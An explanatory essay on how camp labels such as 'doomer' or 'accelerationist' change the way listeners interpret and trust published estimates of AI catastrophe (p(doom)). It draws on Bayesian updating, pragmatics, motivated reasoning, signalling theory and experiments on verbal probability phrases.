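# How group labels change the way estimates of AI catastrophe are read

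## Camps, labels and probabilities in the AI risk debate

People who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes estimate the probability that it will cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Such an estimate is informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Journalists and opponents often introduce the person giving it with a camp label, such as "doomer", "accelerationist", "AI safety" or "AI ethics". A camp label assigns a speaker to a side in the debate about AI, whether the speaker or someone else chose the label.

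A speaker's group label might affect how listeners respond to an estimate in two ways. They might take the estimate to mean something different, or they might understand it but believe it less. These effects are easy to confuse. Clearer wording can fix a misunderstanding, but it probably does little for listeners who understand the estimate and distrust the speaker.

### The term p(doom)

The first known use of "p(doom)" is in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of advanced technology. The programmer Tim Tyler wondered why p(doom) had been "so consistently overestimated", and suggested that people who announce the end of the world want attention or want to be heroes. He was writing about doomsday predictions in general, and the Doomsday Clock was one of his examples. So the term seems to have first appeared together with a reason to distrust people who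 give high numbers.

For years, the term "P(doom)" was used mostly by LessWrong readers and AI researchers. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn of AI's dangers. It reached a much larger public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, called the term "suddenly mainstream".

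A p(doom) expresses a degree of belief. *What is "p(doom)"?*, an explainer for newcomers, notes that people who give a figure of 20% do not mean that doom has happened in 20% of some set of past cases. "Doom" usually stands for an existential catastrophe, which Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe as one from which humanity could never recover its full potential. That covers both extinction and permanent loss of control. But speakers do not agree on the outcome, date or conditions the term refers to. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI kills everyone at any time, ever. Hubinger's figure, by contrast, covers ten years.

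Public estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe span almost the whole scale. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put it below 0.01%. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put it at 99.99%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts to find out why their estimates differ so much. The figures also change as other people repeat them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists LeCun at "a confident 0%" and Geoffrey Hinton at about 50%, while Scribner has Hinton at 10–20%. Hinton has given both numbers, the higher as a personal impression and the lower as an all-things-considered view.

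### The camp labels

People mostly apply "doomer" to others, often as an insult. The word covers at least two views. One is that AI-caused extinction is plausible enough to justify sacrifices to prevent it, which many AI researchers and several heads of AI companies believe. The other is that extinction is highly probable, which is the position of Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California. (In arguments about climate change, "doomer" tends to mean someone who thinks action is pointless, a view few people in the AI debate hold.) Some speakers reserve the word for people whose p(doom) is above roughly 80%, while others apply it to anyone seriously worried, even at 5%. Someone who says 20% is therefore a doomer only by the looser standard. Using the word also mixes up how likely catastrophe is with what to do about it, though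 people with the same estimate can disagree about whether to slow AI down.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is an example of how poorly the label "doomer" matches a person's estimate of the risk. "I get very angry when people call me a doomer," Amodei told a podcast in July 2025. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, reports that in the same interview Amodei dismissed as "nonsense" the arguments of certain doomers that nobody can build AI safely. Asked for a p(doom) seven weeks later, Amodei said "I really hate that term", then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). A lower estimate would be enough for many people to be called doomers, yet Amodei rejects the label and applies it to others.

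"Accelerationist" is different because the best-known accelerationists chose the label themselves. It refers to people who want faster technological progress and expect it to solve humanity's problems. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a "techno-optimist manifesto" in 2023 and often posts "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism. The label describes an attitude to progress and doesn't imply a particular probability of catastrophe, though Andreessen's p(doom) is 0%.

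"AI safety" and "AI ethics" are names that two research communities use for themselves. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe safety research as centred on technical guarantees, keeping AI systems under control and existential risk. Ethics research deals with fairness, accountability and the harms that deployed systems already cause. People on the ethics side often complain that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from those harms. Lennard (2026) directs this complaint at company executives in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) calls the two communities "often opposing camps" and adds that "AI alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue human values, sometimes counts as a third.

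The labels "safety" and "ethics" partly reflect a real division among researchers. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers using lists of safety and ethics keywords, and found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties joined authors of the same category. Still, 51% of authors with two or more papers had matched keywords from both lists. The method sorts people by vocabulary and collaborators, so it can't show what probability anyone assigns to catastrophe. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) argue in *Views on AI aren't binary* that the two-camp picture is a stereotype because the camps overlap, disagree internally and leave many views out. They do think one root difference is how likely each side considers AI to escape human control. They also object that reserving "safety" for extinction risk implies that biased policing software is not a safety matter for the people it harms, and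 that "ethics" is misleading because concern for future generations is itself an ethical position.

The last label, "effective altruist", refers to a movement that tries to find the best ways to help others and act on them. Members use the name themselves. The movement has heavily influenced AI safety research because many of its members regard preventing human extinction as a moral priority. Critics of AI safety therefore often use the label to explain why somebody believes in the risk. But people outside the movement can also hold a high p(doom), and members may be mainly interested in other causes, such as providing malaria nets.

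### From one person's belief to another's

Suppose a newspaper quotes two people with the same job and the same record as saying "there is a 20% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe". The newspaper introduces one as a computer scientist and the other as a doomer. Three steps separate what each speaker believes from what the reader comes to believe.

The speaker first has to put a belief into words or a number, and much of the detail can be lost. Someone whose estimate ranges from 5% to 50% may say 20% because an interviewer wants a single figure. Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". Amodei replaced "doom" with a vaguer event in his answer.

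The listener then decodes the statement by judging what probability the speaker meant. Even when the speaker gives a number, the listener has to settle what event it refers to, by what date, and how firmly the speaker holds it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *taboo p doom* points out that "P(doom)" can also suggest the probability that a bad outcome is inevitable. A listener who mistakenly read "20%" that way would conclude that the speaker's total probability of catastrophe was higher, since the total would also include avoidable catastrophes. A label could push decoding in either direction. On hearing "doomer", one listener may suspect that the speaker privately believes 80% and said 20% to sound moderate, while another may assume that doomers say "20%" when they mean something more like 8%.

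According to Axios, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI lab, whereas outsiders hear something like Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. This is a reporter's observation, without data on listeners, and only part of it concerns how people interpret the number. The researcher and the passenger might agree on what 10% means but differ in how much danger they will accept.

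The last step is acceptance: how far listeners move their own probability after hearing the speaker's. A simple way to picture it is

new belief = old belief + *w* × (decoded probability − old belief)

where *w* is the weight the listener gives the speaker, from 0 (ignore) to 1 (adopt the estimate outright). Real listeners may follow no such rule, but it helps to show why the steps are hard to tell apart. Take a reader who starts at 2%, with invented numbers for the rest:

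| Speaker of "20%" | Decoded as | Weight *w* | Reader ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientist | 20% | 1/3 | 8% |
| "Doomer", trusted less | 20% | 1/9 | 4% |
| "Doomer", read differently | 8% | 1/3 | 4% |

In both of the lower rows, the label halves the reader's final belief to 4%. In one, the reader understood what the speaker meant but gave the estimate less weight. In the other, the reader trusted the speaker as much as the computer scientist but moved towards a number the speaker never meant. An experimenter who asks only "how likely do you now think it is?" can't distinguish the two cases, and must also ask what the reader thought the speaker meant.

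### Distortion and justified discounting

Giving a statement less weight because of who made it is called source discounting, and it is often sensible. As Harford points out, people make forecasts for attention and for reputation as well as for accuracy. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, did well by advertising the predictions that had come true. A listener who learns that a speaker has a poor record, or a stake in being believed, has good grounds for lowering *w*. Many people read Hubinger's post as fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public, Axios reported. Right or wrong, that suspicion concerns an interest that could bias the estimate. (It attaches to an employer, though, and would apply to a cheerful Anthropic employee too.)

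Distortion is a narrower category, covering changes in decoding or acceptance that the label causes but that aren't justified by what the listener can learn from it about the speaker's reliability. Reliability here includes how the speaker uses words. If people in AI safety usually count permanent loss of control as doom, a listener who uses the label to work out that "20%" covers this outcome has decoded the estimate better. How much a speaker's record or interests should lead a listener to discount an estimate depends on a rule for weighing testimony, and theorists offer more than one.

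If people are called "doomers" because they give high estimates, the label adds no information once the listener has heard the speaker say 20%. The listener may have excellent reasons to think 20% is too high, but those reasons apply equally to the computer scientist who gave the same estimate, so they can't justify treating the two speakers differently. The label justifies a discount only if it adds information, as it sometimes does. When members of a close community influence one another's estimates, ten of them saying 20% is weaker evidence than ten strangers saying it. That is a reason to discount the group's combined estimates, but only a modest reason to discount any one member's. Labels can also distort upward, as when listeners give extra weight to a speaker from their own camp who has done nothing to earn it.

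### What kinds of evidence exist

Different kinds of research bear on different steps, and some of it comes from outside the AI debate. The reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tie words such as "likely" to fixed numerical ranges, and researchers have tested whether readers interpret those words as the panel intends.

| Evidence | Step it mainly bears on | What it leaves open |
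|---|---|---|
| Theory | Decoding and acceptance | How large any effect is |
| Experiments on probability words and numbers | Decoding | Whether an AI label shifts the reading |
| Studies of the IPCC's scale | Decoding | What happens when the source is a person from a camp |
| Experiments that change the speaker | Acceptance, sometimes decoding | Whether results carry over to AI labels |
| Surveys of AI forecasters | Putting a belief into a number; what a label reveals | How listeners respond |
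| Observation of the public debate | All of them at once | Which step a reaction comes from |

No published experiment seems to have randomly attached AI camp labels, such as "doomer", to a probability of catastrophe and measured how listeners interpreted it. Most conclusions about these labels' effects are therefore inferred from research in neighbouring fields.

The closest direct research comes from pilot surveys by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, on how much the public likes various names and causes. In one, about 2,100 American adults saw a term such as "effective altruism" or "longtermism" (the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority), a description without the term, or both. Most terms were liked less alone than with a description, largely because more people gave neutral answers, perhaps not knowing what the words meant. Longtermism was rated poorly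 in all three versions, so its name can't fully explain the low ratings. In another survey, of about 1,200 British adults, "AI safety" was among the best-liked items, slightly ahead of effective altruism and far ahead of longtermism.

These results give some reason to doubt that "AI safety" puts the general public off, though Rethink Priorities warns that the samples could detect only fairly large differences. They are much weaker evidence about how people read probabilities, because respondents were asked how much they liked a cause or movement and not what they thought one of its members meant by "20%".

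## Theories of how a label could change the message

There is no direct experiment to go on, but there are four main accounts of how a camp label could change the way an estimate is read. In Bayesian source discounting, the listener treats the estimate as evidence and decides how much weight to give it based on who the speaker is. In pragmatics, the listener works out what the speaker meant from what the speaker chose to say. In motivated reading, the listener leans towards the interpretation they would prefer. In signalling, the speaker may pick a number partly to show which side they are on. One conversation could involve all four, but they differ on which step the label affects and on whether clearer wording would help.

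### The estimate as evidence

Bayes' rule gives the change in a probability that new evidence warrants. For a listener who hears a report from a member of some camp, it is easiest to write in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(report | risk high, camp) / P(report | risk low, camp)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the report would be if the risk were high with how probable it would be if the risk were low. If the two probabilities are equal, the report carries no information about the risk, and the listener should not change their estimate.

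Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk from AI is high, which is odds of 1:9. A computer scientist then puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 20%. The listener expects a computer scientist to give that estimate with probability 0.6 if the risk is high and 0.1 if it is low. The likelihood ratio is 6, so the odds become 6:9 and the listener moves from 10% to 40%. Now suppose the speaker is instead labeled a "doomer", and the listener expects doomers to say 20% with probability 0.9 if the risk is high and 0.8 if it is low. The ratio is only 1.125, so the listener moves from 10% to about 11%.

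The 40% and 11%, which come from invented inputs, are probabilities that the risk is high, not probabilities of catastrophe. If "high" means a 30% chance of catastrophe and "low" means 1%, the listener's own p(doom) starts at about 4%. It rises to 13% after the computer scientist speaks and stays at about 4% after the doomer speaks. The listener fully understood both speakers, so the difference comes entirely from how much the listener accepted each speaker's claim.

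The doomer's estimate counts for little because the listener expected it whether the risk is high or low. The listener doesn't have to think doomers are dishonest or stupid. By the same logic, a statement the listener wouldn't expect from the speaker's group should count for more. Suppose accelerationists say "20%" with probability 0.06 if the risk is high and 0.005 if it is low. Both probabilities are tiny, but the first is 12 times the second, so an accelerationist who did say "20%" would raise the listener's probability that the risk is high from 10% to 57%.

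A listener may instead believe that a camp's estimates are informative but too high. Someone who thinks doomers inflate the odds fourfold would convert 20% (odds of 1:4) to about 6% (odds of 1:16). This correction recovers exactly what an unbiased speaker would have said, provided the inflation is constant and fourfold. If doomers privately believe 6% and say 20% for effect, the correction is part of decoding, because it recovers what they believe. If they sincerely believe 20%, it is part of acceptance, because the listener understands their estimate but disagrees with it.

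People can do this sort of reasoning well when they know the speaker's motives. *Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication* (2025) compares a Bayesian model with two preregistered online experiments on financial, property and medical advice, with 626 and 555 participants in the United States. Participants discounted advice when a selfish speaker stood to gain by manipulating them, but less so when the speaker seemed benevolent. When speaker and listener shared the payoff, incentives increased trust, contrary to a simple rule of distrusting anyone with a stake. A camp label is a much poorer cue than a stated payoff, since a listener can't learn from "doomer" what the speaker gains by putting the chance of catastrophe at 20%.

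### What the speaker could have said instead

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners infer more than a sentence's literal meaning because they assume the speaker is trying to be helpful. "Some of the passengers survived" is literally true even if all of them did, but listeners take it to mean that some died, because a helpful speaker who knew otherwise would have said "all".

Rational speech act models express this idea mathematically. *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (2021) describes the basic version, which has three layers. For estimates of AI catastrophe, let *s* be the probability the speaker believes and *u* the words the speaker uses.

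- A literal listener rules out every *s* for which *u* would be false: P_lit(*s* | *u*).
- A speaker tends to choose the words that would be most informative to that listener: P_S(*u* | *s*) ∝ exp(α × U(*u*; *s*)). U measures how informative *u* is about *s*, and a higher α means that the speaker picks the best words more reliably.
- A pragmatic listener reasons backwards from the speaker's choice: P_PL(*s* | *u*) ∝ P_S(*u* | *s*) × P(*s*).

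A label can change P(*s*), the listener's idea of what this speaker probably believes before the speaker has said anything. Suppose a speaker believes 5%, 20% or 80% and can use one of three phrases. "A small chance" fits only 5%, "likely" fits only 80%, and "a serious chance" fits all three. The speaker writes for readers who start with no idea which it is. With α at 1 and U as the logarithm of P_lit, a speaker who believes 20% always says "a serious chance". A speaker who believes 5% or 80% says it a quarter of the time and otherwise uses the more exact phrase.

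Now the listener hears "a serious chance". If the speaker has no label, the listener starts by treating the three possible beliefs, 5%, 20% and 80%, as equally likely. If the speaker is labelled a doomer, the listener starts by giving those beliefs probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%, respectively.

| Listener's reading of "a serious chance" | Speaker believes 5% | Speaker believes 20% | Speaker believes 80% |
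|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled speaker | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| Doomer | 5% | 63% | 32% |
| Doomer, if the listener ignores the other phrases | 10% | 30% | 60% |

The label nearly doubles the chance that the listener thinks the speaker means 80%. But considering what else the speaker could have said limits the label's effect, because a doomer who believed 80% would probably have said "likely". A hurried listener who skips that step ends up with the stereotype unchanged.

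If the speaker says "20%", only one of the three beliefs fits, so the label can't change the listener's interpretation unless the listener suspects that the number isn't meant literally. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) cites models of this non-literal use of number words. It also cites work by Michele Herbstritt and Michael Franke on probability expressions, including stacked ones such as "certainly possible", in cases where speakers are themselves unsure of the probability, which is close to the position of somebody asked for a p(doom).

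A numerical probability of doom doesn't specify the outcome, so readers may use the speaker's label to infer which outcomes the speaker counts as doom. On the pragmatic account, a label should therefore matter most when the speaker uses vague words or leaves the outcome undefined. If the speaker instead says "a 20% chance that AI kills everyone by 2100", the label should lose most of its effect on what readers take the estimate to mean.

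### Reading towards the preferred answer

Bayesian and pragmatic listeners both want to get things right. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people often reason toward a particular conclusion instead, but need a justification that would look reasonable to a fair observer. Motivated reading should therefore be strongest where the material allows several defensible interpretations, so it should affect "a real possibility" more than "20%".

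The legal scholar Dan Kahan's theory of identity-protective cognition explains through incentives why people would want a particular answer about a risk they can't influence. One person's opinion about climate change has practically no effect on the climate, but that person can lose friends or standing at work for holding an opinion their peers reject. An abstract from *Nature Climate Change*, reproduced in the blog post *From the pages of Nature's Climate Change Journal* (2012), describes a conflict between people's personal interest in sharing the beliefs of those close to them and the collective interest in using the best science.

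On this theory, listeners use a label to judge how their own group would react if they agreed with an estimate. A bare "20%" isn't associated with any group. When the same number comes from a doomer, a listener whose colleagues laugh at doomers has a reason to look for faults in it, while a listener whose friends all work in AI safety has a reason to accept it without scrutiny. The direction of the effect therefore depends on the listener's own group.

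A rival to Kahan's theory holds that people misjudge risks because they rely on quick, intuitive thinking. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Bounded rationality* explains that, if this were right, disagreement between cultural groups should fade among people who are good at careful analysis. Its abstract reports that on climate change, the groups were instead furthest apart among the members of the public with the most scientific literacy and technical reasoning ability. Kahan's explanation is that skilled reasoners are better at justifying what their group believes.

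The same pattern has a more innocent explanation, however. Careful thinkers may simply be better at making new evidence fit with everything else they believe, and people in different groups start out believing different things. This is a general difficulty with motivated reading. A listener who rejects a doomer's estimate because accepting it would be embarrassing looks, from outside, just like a listener who sincerely thinks doomers are unreliable. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to measure prior beliefs and trust separately, or change the motive while leaving the evidence alone, for instance by paying for accurate answers. (Experiments on how people interpret probability words have gone some way towards this.)

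### Numbers as badges

Signalling explains part of the label's effect by what the speaker does, whereas the three accounts so far explain it by how the listener thinks. Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, gives the example of ripped jeans, which look damaged until one notices who wears them, and then the rips look like a sign of belonging. Jansson extends this to beliefs. When opinions come in bundles, somebody who believes one thing can expect others to assume they believe the rest and to place them in a group. People also withhold information that would spoil the image they want to present.

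A p(doom) could easily work this way. If everyone in a researcher's circle gives an estimate between 10% and 30%, saying 20% is comfortable, while saying 1% or 90% invites an argument. Tim Tyler's 2009 complaint that people announce the end of the world for attention was also a signalling account, but it was about people who want to stand out. Both motives make an estimate less informative, but wanting to fit in pulls estimates together, while wanting attention pushes them to extremes.

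Pulling estimates together obscures people's beliefs more than steady exaggeration does. Suppose the usual answer in a camp is 20%, and each member states a figure halfway between their own belief and 20% on a log-odds scale. Someone who believes 2% says about 7%, and someone who believes 50% says 33%. A listener who knows the rule can still work out what each person believes. But as the pull gets stronger, all the stated figures approach 20%, and in the limit the listener can't recover the beliefs. This is one way a listener could end up with probabilities as close together as the 0.9 and 0.8 in the doomer example.

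The standard theory of signalling in economics comes from Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, in which employers learn something from a qualification because able workers can get it more easily. Speakers risk almost nothing by giving a p(doom) to people who agree with it. An estimate that annoys the speaker's own side, such as an accelerationist's 20%, is riskier to give, so listeners have reason to pay more attention to it. Nobody seems to have tested whether AI researchers adjust their estimates to suit their audience. Comparing what the same people say in public and in confidence would be a good start.

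### When opposite reactions can both be rational

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) show in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that one person can become more worried after reading an estimate while another becomes less worried, without either being irrational. In one example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and Bob thinks Smith is playing black, so they draw opposite conclusions about who is the stronger player, though neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

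If two people agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, it must move their beliefs in the same direction, however far apart they begin. They can move in opposite directions only if some other belief affects what evidence they expect, even when the truth of the hypothesis is held fixed. Beliefs about a camp can do this, since they affect what a listener expects a doomer to say whether or not AI is dangerous.

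The fourfold correction is large enough that a warning can leave a consistent reader less worried than before. Suppose two readers both put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and both move a third of the way towards the estimate they take from a message. A doomer says 20%. The first reader makes no correction and goes up to 13%. The second divides the odds by four, which gives 6%, and goes down to just under 9%.

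Jern and colleagues used the same approach on a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Both groups became more convinced of what they already thought. In the reconstruction, Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime but thinks there is only a 20% chance that most experts agree. Studies support the truth 90% of the time if the experts are right and 50% of the time if they are wrong. Conflicting results are more likely if the experts are wrong, so they strengthen Alice's suspicion that the experts are wrong, and her confidence in deterrence rises from 80% to about 88%. Bob starts with the opposite beliefs, and his confidence falls from 20% to 12%.

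They don't claim that the participants in 1979 reasoned like this, only that the data can't rule it out. When they filled in networks of the suitable kinds with random probabilities, between 5% and 12% produced divergence, so it is uncommon but not extremely rare. They also ran an experiment in which people with different induced beliefs saw contradictory medical test results. In the version with an extra forced-choice question, 43% of participants became more certain when that was the correct response, compared with 22% in the control condition. Without the question, the most common response was to become less certain, which was wrong.

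John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky applied this kind of model to climate change in 2016. They told some of their 325 American and 400 Australian participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Acceptance rose overall but fell among Americans who strongly supported free markets. In the fitted model, Americans put the probability that untrustworthy scientists would reach a consensus even if humans were not causing the warming at 0.84, and Australians put it at 0.48. People who expect scientists to agree regardless have little reason to change their minds when they learn of a consensus. But Cook and Lewandowsky, with Ullrich Ecker, later failed to reproduce the drop in a larger American sample. The model shows how such a reaction could be coherent, but it is unclear how often the reaction occurs.

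### What a consistent listener can still get wrong

Bayes' rule takes the listener's beliefs about the camp as given, even if they are wrong. If doomers inflate the odds by half, "20%" should be corrected to 14%, and a listener who believes they inflate the odds fourfold will arrive at 6%, which is far too low. If doomers don't inflate the odds at all, any correction distorts the estimate. *Why Bayesian agents polarize* traces the division among idealised reasoners to two practices combined, judging sources by whether they say what one expects and allowing that a source may be systematically biased. Neither is unreasonable, but together they can lead a listener to increasingly distrust a source that is right.

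Where listeners get their beliefs about a camp therefore matters a great deal. Jansson distinguishes content filtering, in which people check whether a claim makes sense, from source filtering, in which they check whether the speaker seems credible. Source filtering is sensible for people who can't judge the evidence directly, and most people hearing about AI catastrophe can't. They can filter by checking how well the speaker's other beliefs match their own. Jansson and Hattiangadi argued in 2025 that when people do this, unrelated beliefs come to be held together and the population divides into groups with different sets of beliefs.

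*Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) finds something similar in simulations where agents learn about two unrelated questions and trust others less the more they disagree with them. With little mistrust, most runs end with everyone holding the true belief on both questions. With enough mistrust, the agents almost always polarise on both. Agents in these models distrust others for disagreeing with them, not for having been wrong. A reader who dislikes effective altruists' views on charity and therefore ignores their estimates of AI risk is doing much the same, without learning whether those estimates are any good. People can also misjudge credibility in favour of their own side. In an American experiment that used statements on which Democrats and Republicans had been equally accurate, participants rated their own side about 9 percentage points more credible.

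Bayesian reasoning offers a partial check on whether a discount is honest. Under the usual assumptions, a person's present belief must equal the average of the beliefs they expect to end up with, weighted by probability. The listener who moves only from 10% to 11% when a doomer says "20%" had expected to hear that figure with a probability of 81%. In the other 19% of cases the doomer says something else, and the listener must then drop to about 5%. So anyone who dismisses a doomer's 20% with "they would say that" should lower their own estimate considerably when a doomer says 1%. A listener who dismisses both is not following Bayes' rule. Jern and colleagues describe an extreme version, a gambler who grows more convinced that a roulette wheel favours red whatever colour comes up.

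This check can be disputed. In *Rational Polarization* (2023), Kevin Dorst agrees that, under standard Bayesian assumptions, it is irrational for people to polarise in a way they could have predicted, whatever their background beliefs or pattern of trust. But he rejects those assumptions because people can often foresee which way their choices will shift their opinions, and they don't seem unreasonable for it.

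Counting the same doubt twice is harder to defend. A simple model from the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann shows how it happens. A source is either reliable and reports the truth, or unreliable and answers at random. Suppose a listener starts with a 10% belief that the risk is high, gives the source a 50% chance of being reliable, and thinks an unreliable source would say "the risk is high" half the time. When the source says the risk is high, the listener's belief should rise to 25%, and trust in the source should fall from 50% to 17% because the claim was surprising. The 25% already accounts for the chance that the source is unreliable, so lowering it again because trust has fallen would count that doubt twice.

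Both changes are correct. The mistake would be to use the new, lower trust to weigh the same statement again, which would bring the listener's belief down to 13%. The 25% already allowed for the possibility that the source was unreliable. This mistake may sound natural in conversation: "They think there's a 20% chance of extinction, so they must be a doomer, and I don't listen to doomers." Here the listener labels the speaker because of the estimate, then treats the label as a separate reason to ignore it.

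Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, model a related error that they call double updating. People use their existing beliefs to interpret ambiguous evidence, then update on that interpretation as if the evidence had been clear. Suppose someone who puts the risk at 10% reads an article that is equally compatible with high and low risk. They should stay at 10%. A double updater decides that the article is probably reassuring, treats it as evidence with a likelihood ratio of, say, one third, and falls to under 4%. After a second such article, they fall to about 1%. Fryer and colleagues tested the model in an online experiment with research summaries on climate change and the death penalty. Dewitt, Lagnado and Fenton, in *Updating Prior Beliefs Based on Ambiguous Evidence*, found a matching error when people had to judge which of two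 causes had produced an effect and then revise how often each cause does so. Neither experiment used camp labels, but a vague p(doom) is also ambiguous evidence, and a label gives people an easy way to interpret it.

### Telling the accounts apart

An experiment that could distinguish the accounts would vary whether the speaker has a label, whether the estimate is a phrase or a number, and whether the speaker defines the catastrophe and gives a date. It would measure decoding and acceptance separately, and record which camp the listeners favour. Testing the signalling account would also require data on speakers. Some of the accounts' predictions overlap, especially for acceptance, where a Bayesian listener and a motivated one can give identical answers.

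| Account | Step the label affects | Words or numbers | Effect of stating the definition | Most distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian source discounting | Acceptance, and decoding if the listener thinks the speaker overstates on purpose | Both | Small, since doubts about the speaker remain | Estimates that go against the speaker's camp move listeners more |
| Pragmatics | Decoding | Mostly words; with numbers, mainly which event the speaker means | Large, and most of the label's effect disappears | The effect depends on which other phrases the speaker could have used |
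| Motivated reading | Both | Words more than numbers for decoding; both for acceptance | Decoding improves, but resistance may move to acceptance | The effect changes direction with the listener's own camp, even at equal prior belief and trust |
| Signalling | The speaker's choice of number, and through it acceptance | Both, especially figures that a camp commonly repeats | Small, unless it commits the speaker to something others can check | Speakers give different estimates in private |

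## Experiments on how people read probability words and numbers

A camp label can change what listeners think a speaker meant only if the speaker's wording is open to interpretation. Psychologists have measured how much room for interpretation different wordings leave, usually by attributing a forecast to a doctor, a financial adviser or an intelligence analyst, none of whom belonged to a camp. The experiments help to show how much a label could change listeners' interpretations, but not how listeners would respond to one.

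### How much readers disagree

More than 5,000 people have taken an online quiz about the probabilities that various phrases convey. Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that their answers varied most for "realistic possibility", which officially means a 40–50% chance in the UK. When asked whether "could happen" or "might happen" is more probable, people split almost evenly. The quiz takers were volunteers, so they may not be typical readers, and they judged the phrases out of context.

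*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports a controlled experiment in which 924 people, about half of them from Australia, read eight sentences from American intelligence reports. In one, analysts predicted that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. Participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the analysts meant, which directly measured how they interpreted the words. American intelligence agencies assign such words fixed ranges, such as 5–20% for "very unlikely" and 55–80% for "likely". One group saw only the words. The others could click through to the official scale, hover over the word to see its range, or read the range in brackets next to the word.

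Wintle and colleagues scored each answer by dividing the overlap between the reader's range and the official range by the total range the two covered. Someone who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, when the official range is 5–20%, scores 53% (10 points of overlap out of 19), so a fairly sensible reading can score well below 100%. The average was 32% for people who saw only words and 66% for people who saw the range in brackets. The clickable scale and the range shown on hovering raised the average only to about 40%, partly because many people ignored them. Fewer than half of those who could open the scale ever did.

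In a later experiment, 1,202 people in Canada and the United States read an invented forecast in which an analyst judged it "likely" or "unlikely" that half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive, or that half would die. Some participants saw only the word, some saw the word with its range on NATO's scale (10–40% for "unlikely", 60–90% for "likely"), and some saw only the range. The NATO figures below are for the 902 participants who had just read the full scale.

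| What readers saw | US scale: overlap | US scale: best estimate in range | NATO scale: overlap | NATO scale: best estimate in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | 32% | 59% | 40% | 40% |
| Word and range | 66% | 82% | 72% | 69% |
| Range only | – | – | 75% | 69% |

The NATO experiment used a more lenient measure of overlap, the share of the reader's own range that fell inside the official one, so the overlap columns aren't comparable. But both experiments found a large benefit from including the range. The NATO experiment also found that adding the word to the range gave no further benefit.

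Readers who saw only the words of NATO's scale gave "likely" and "unlikely" almost the same median reading, at or near 50%. This was partly because 23% of them answered exactly 50%, compared with 3% of those who saw only the numerical range. An answer of 50% can mean "an even chance" or "I have no idea". About one in ten readers of the words gave 50% with no range around it, which suggests that they didn't translate the word into a number. It may not make much sense to ask whether a label changed the probability these readers had in mind.

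Disagreement between readers doesn't by itself show that a label could sway any of them. Suppose one person always takes "unlikely" to mean 10% and another always takes it to mean 40%. They disagree, but neither would change their reading if they learned that the speaker was a doomer. To find out how easily a reading changes, experimenters have to keep the phrase the same and vary something else.

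### Which way a phrase points

Two phrases can convey the same probability and still leave different impressions. "There is a small chance" draws attention to the event happening, while "it is unlikely" draws attention to it not happening. Psychologists call this property directionality. Reviewing decades of work on these "two faces of probability", Teigen (2025) compares them to textbook pictures in which figure and ground can switch.

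The directionality of a phrase can affect what people think they should do, even when the probability it conveys is the same. Teigen and Brun (1999), in *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions*, described a medical treatment as having "some possibility" of being effective or as "quite uncertain" to be effective. Almost three times as many people endorsed the treatment under the first description, although a control group gave the two phrases the same numerical probabilities.

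A phrase's directionality is also distinct from the size of the probability it conveys. *Combining verbal forecasts* (Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre, 2022) separated the two in an experiment with 597 people in the UK and Ireland. Participants read one analyst's forecast that a share price would rise and judged how likely a rise was, then read an identical forecast from a second analyst and judged again. Out of context, they took "a chance" to mean 42% on average and "not completely certain" to mean 52%. Yet reading "a chance" a second time made them think a rise was more likely, while reading "not completely certain" a second time made them think it was less likely.

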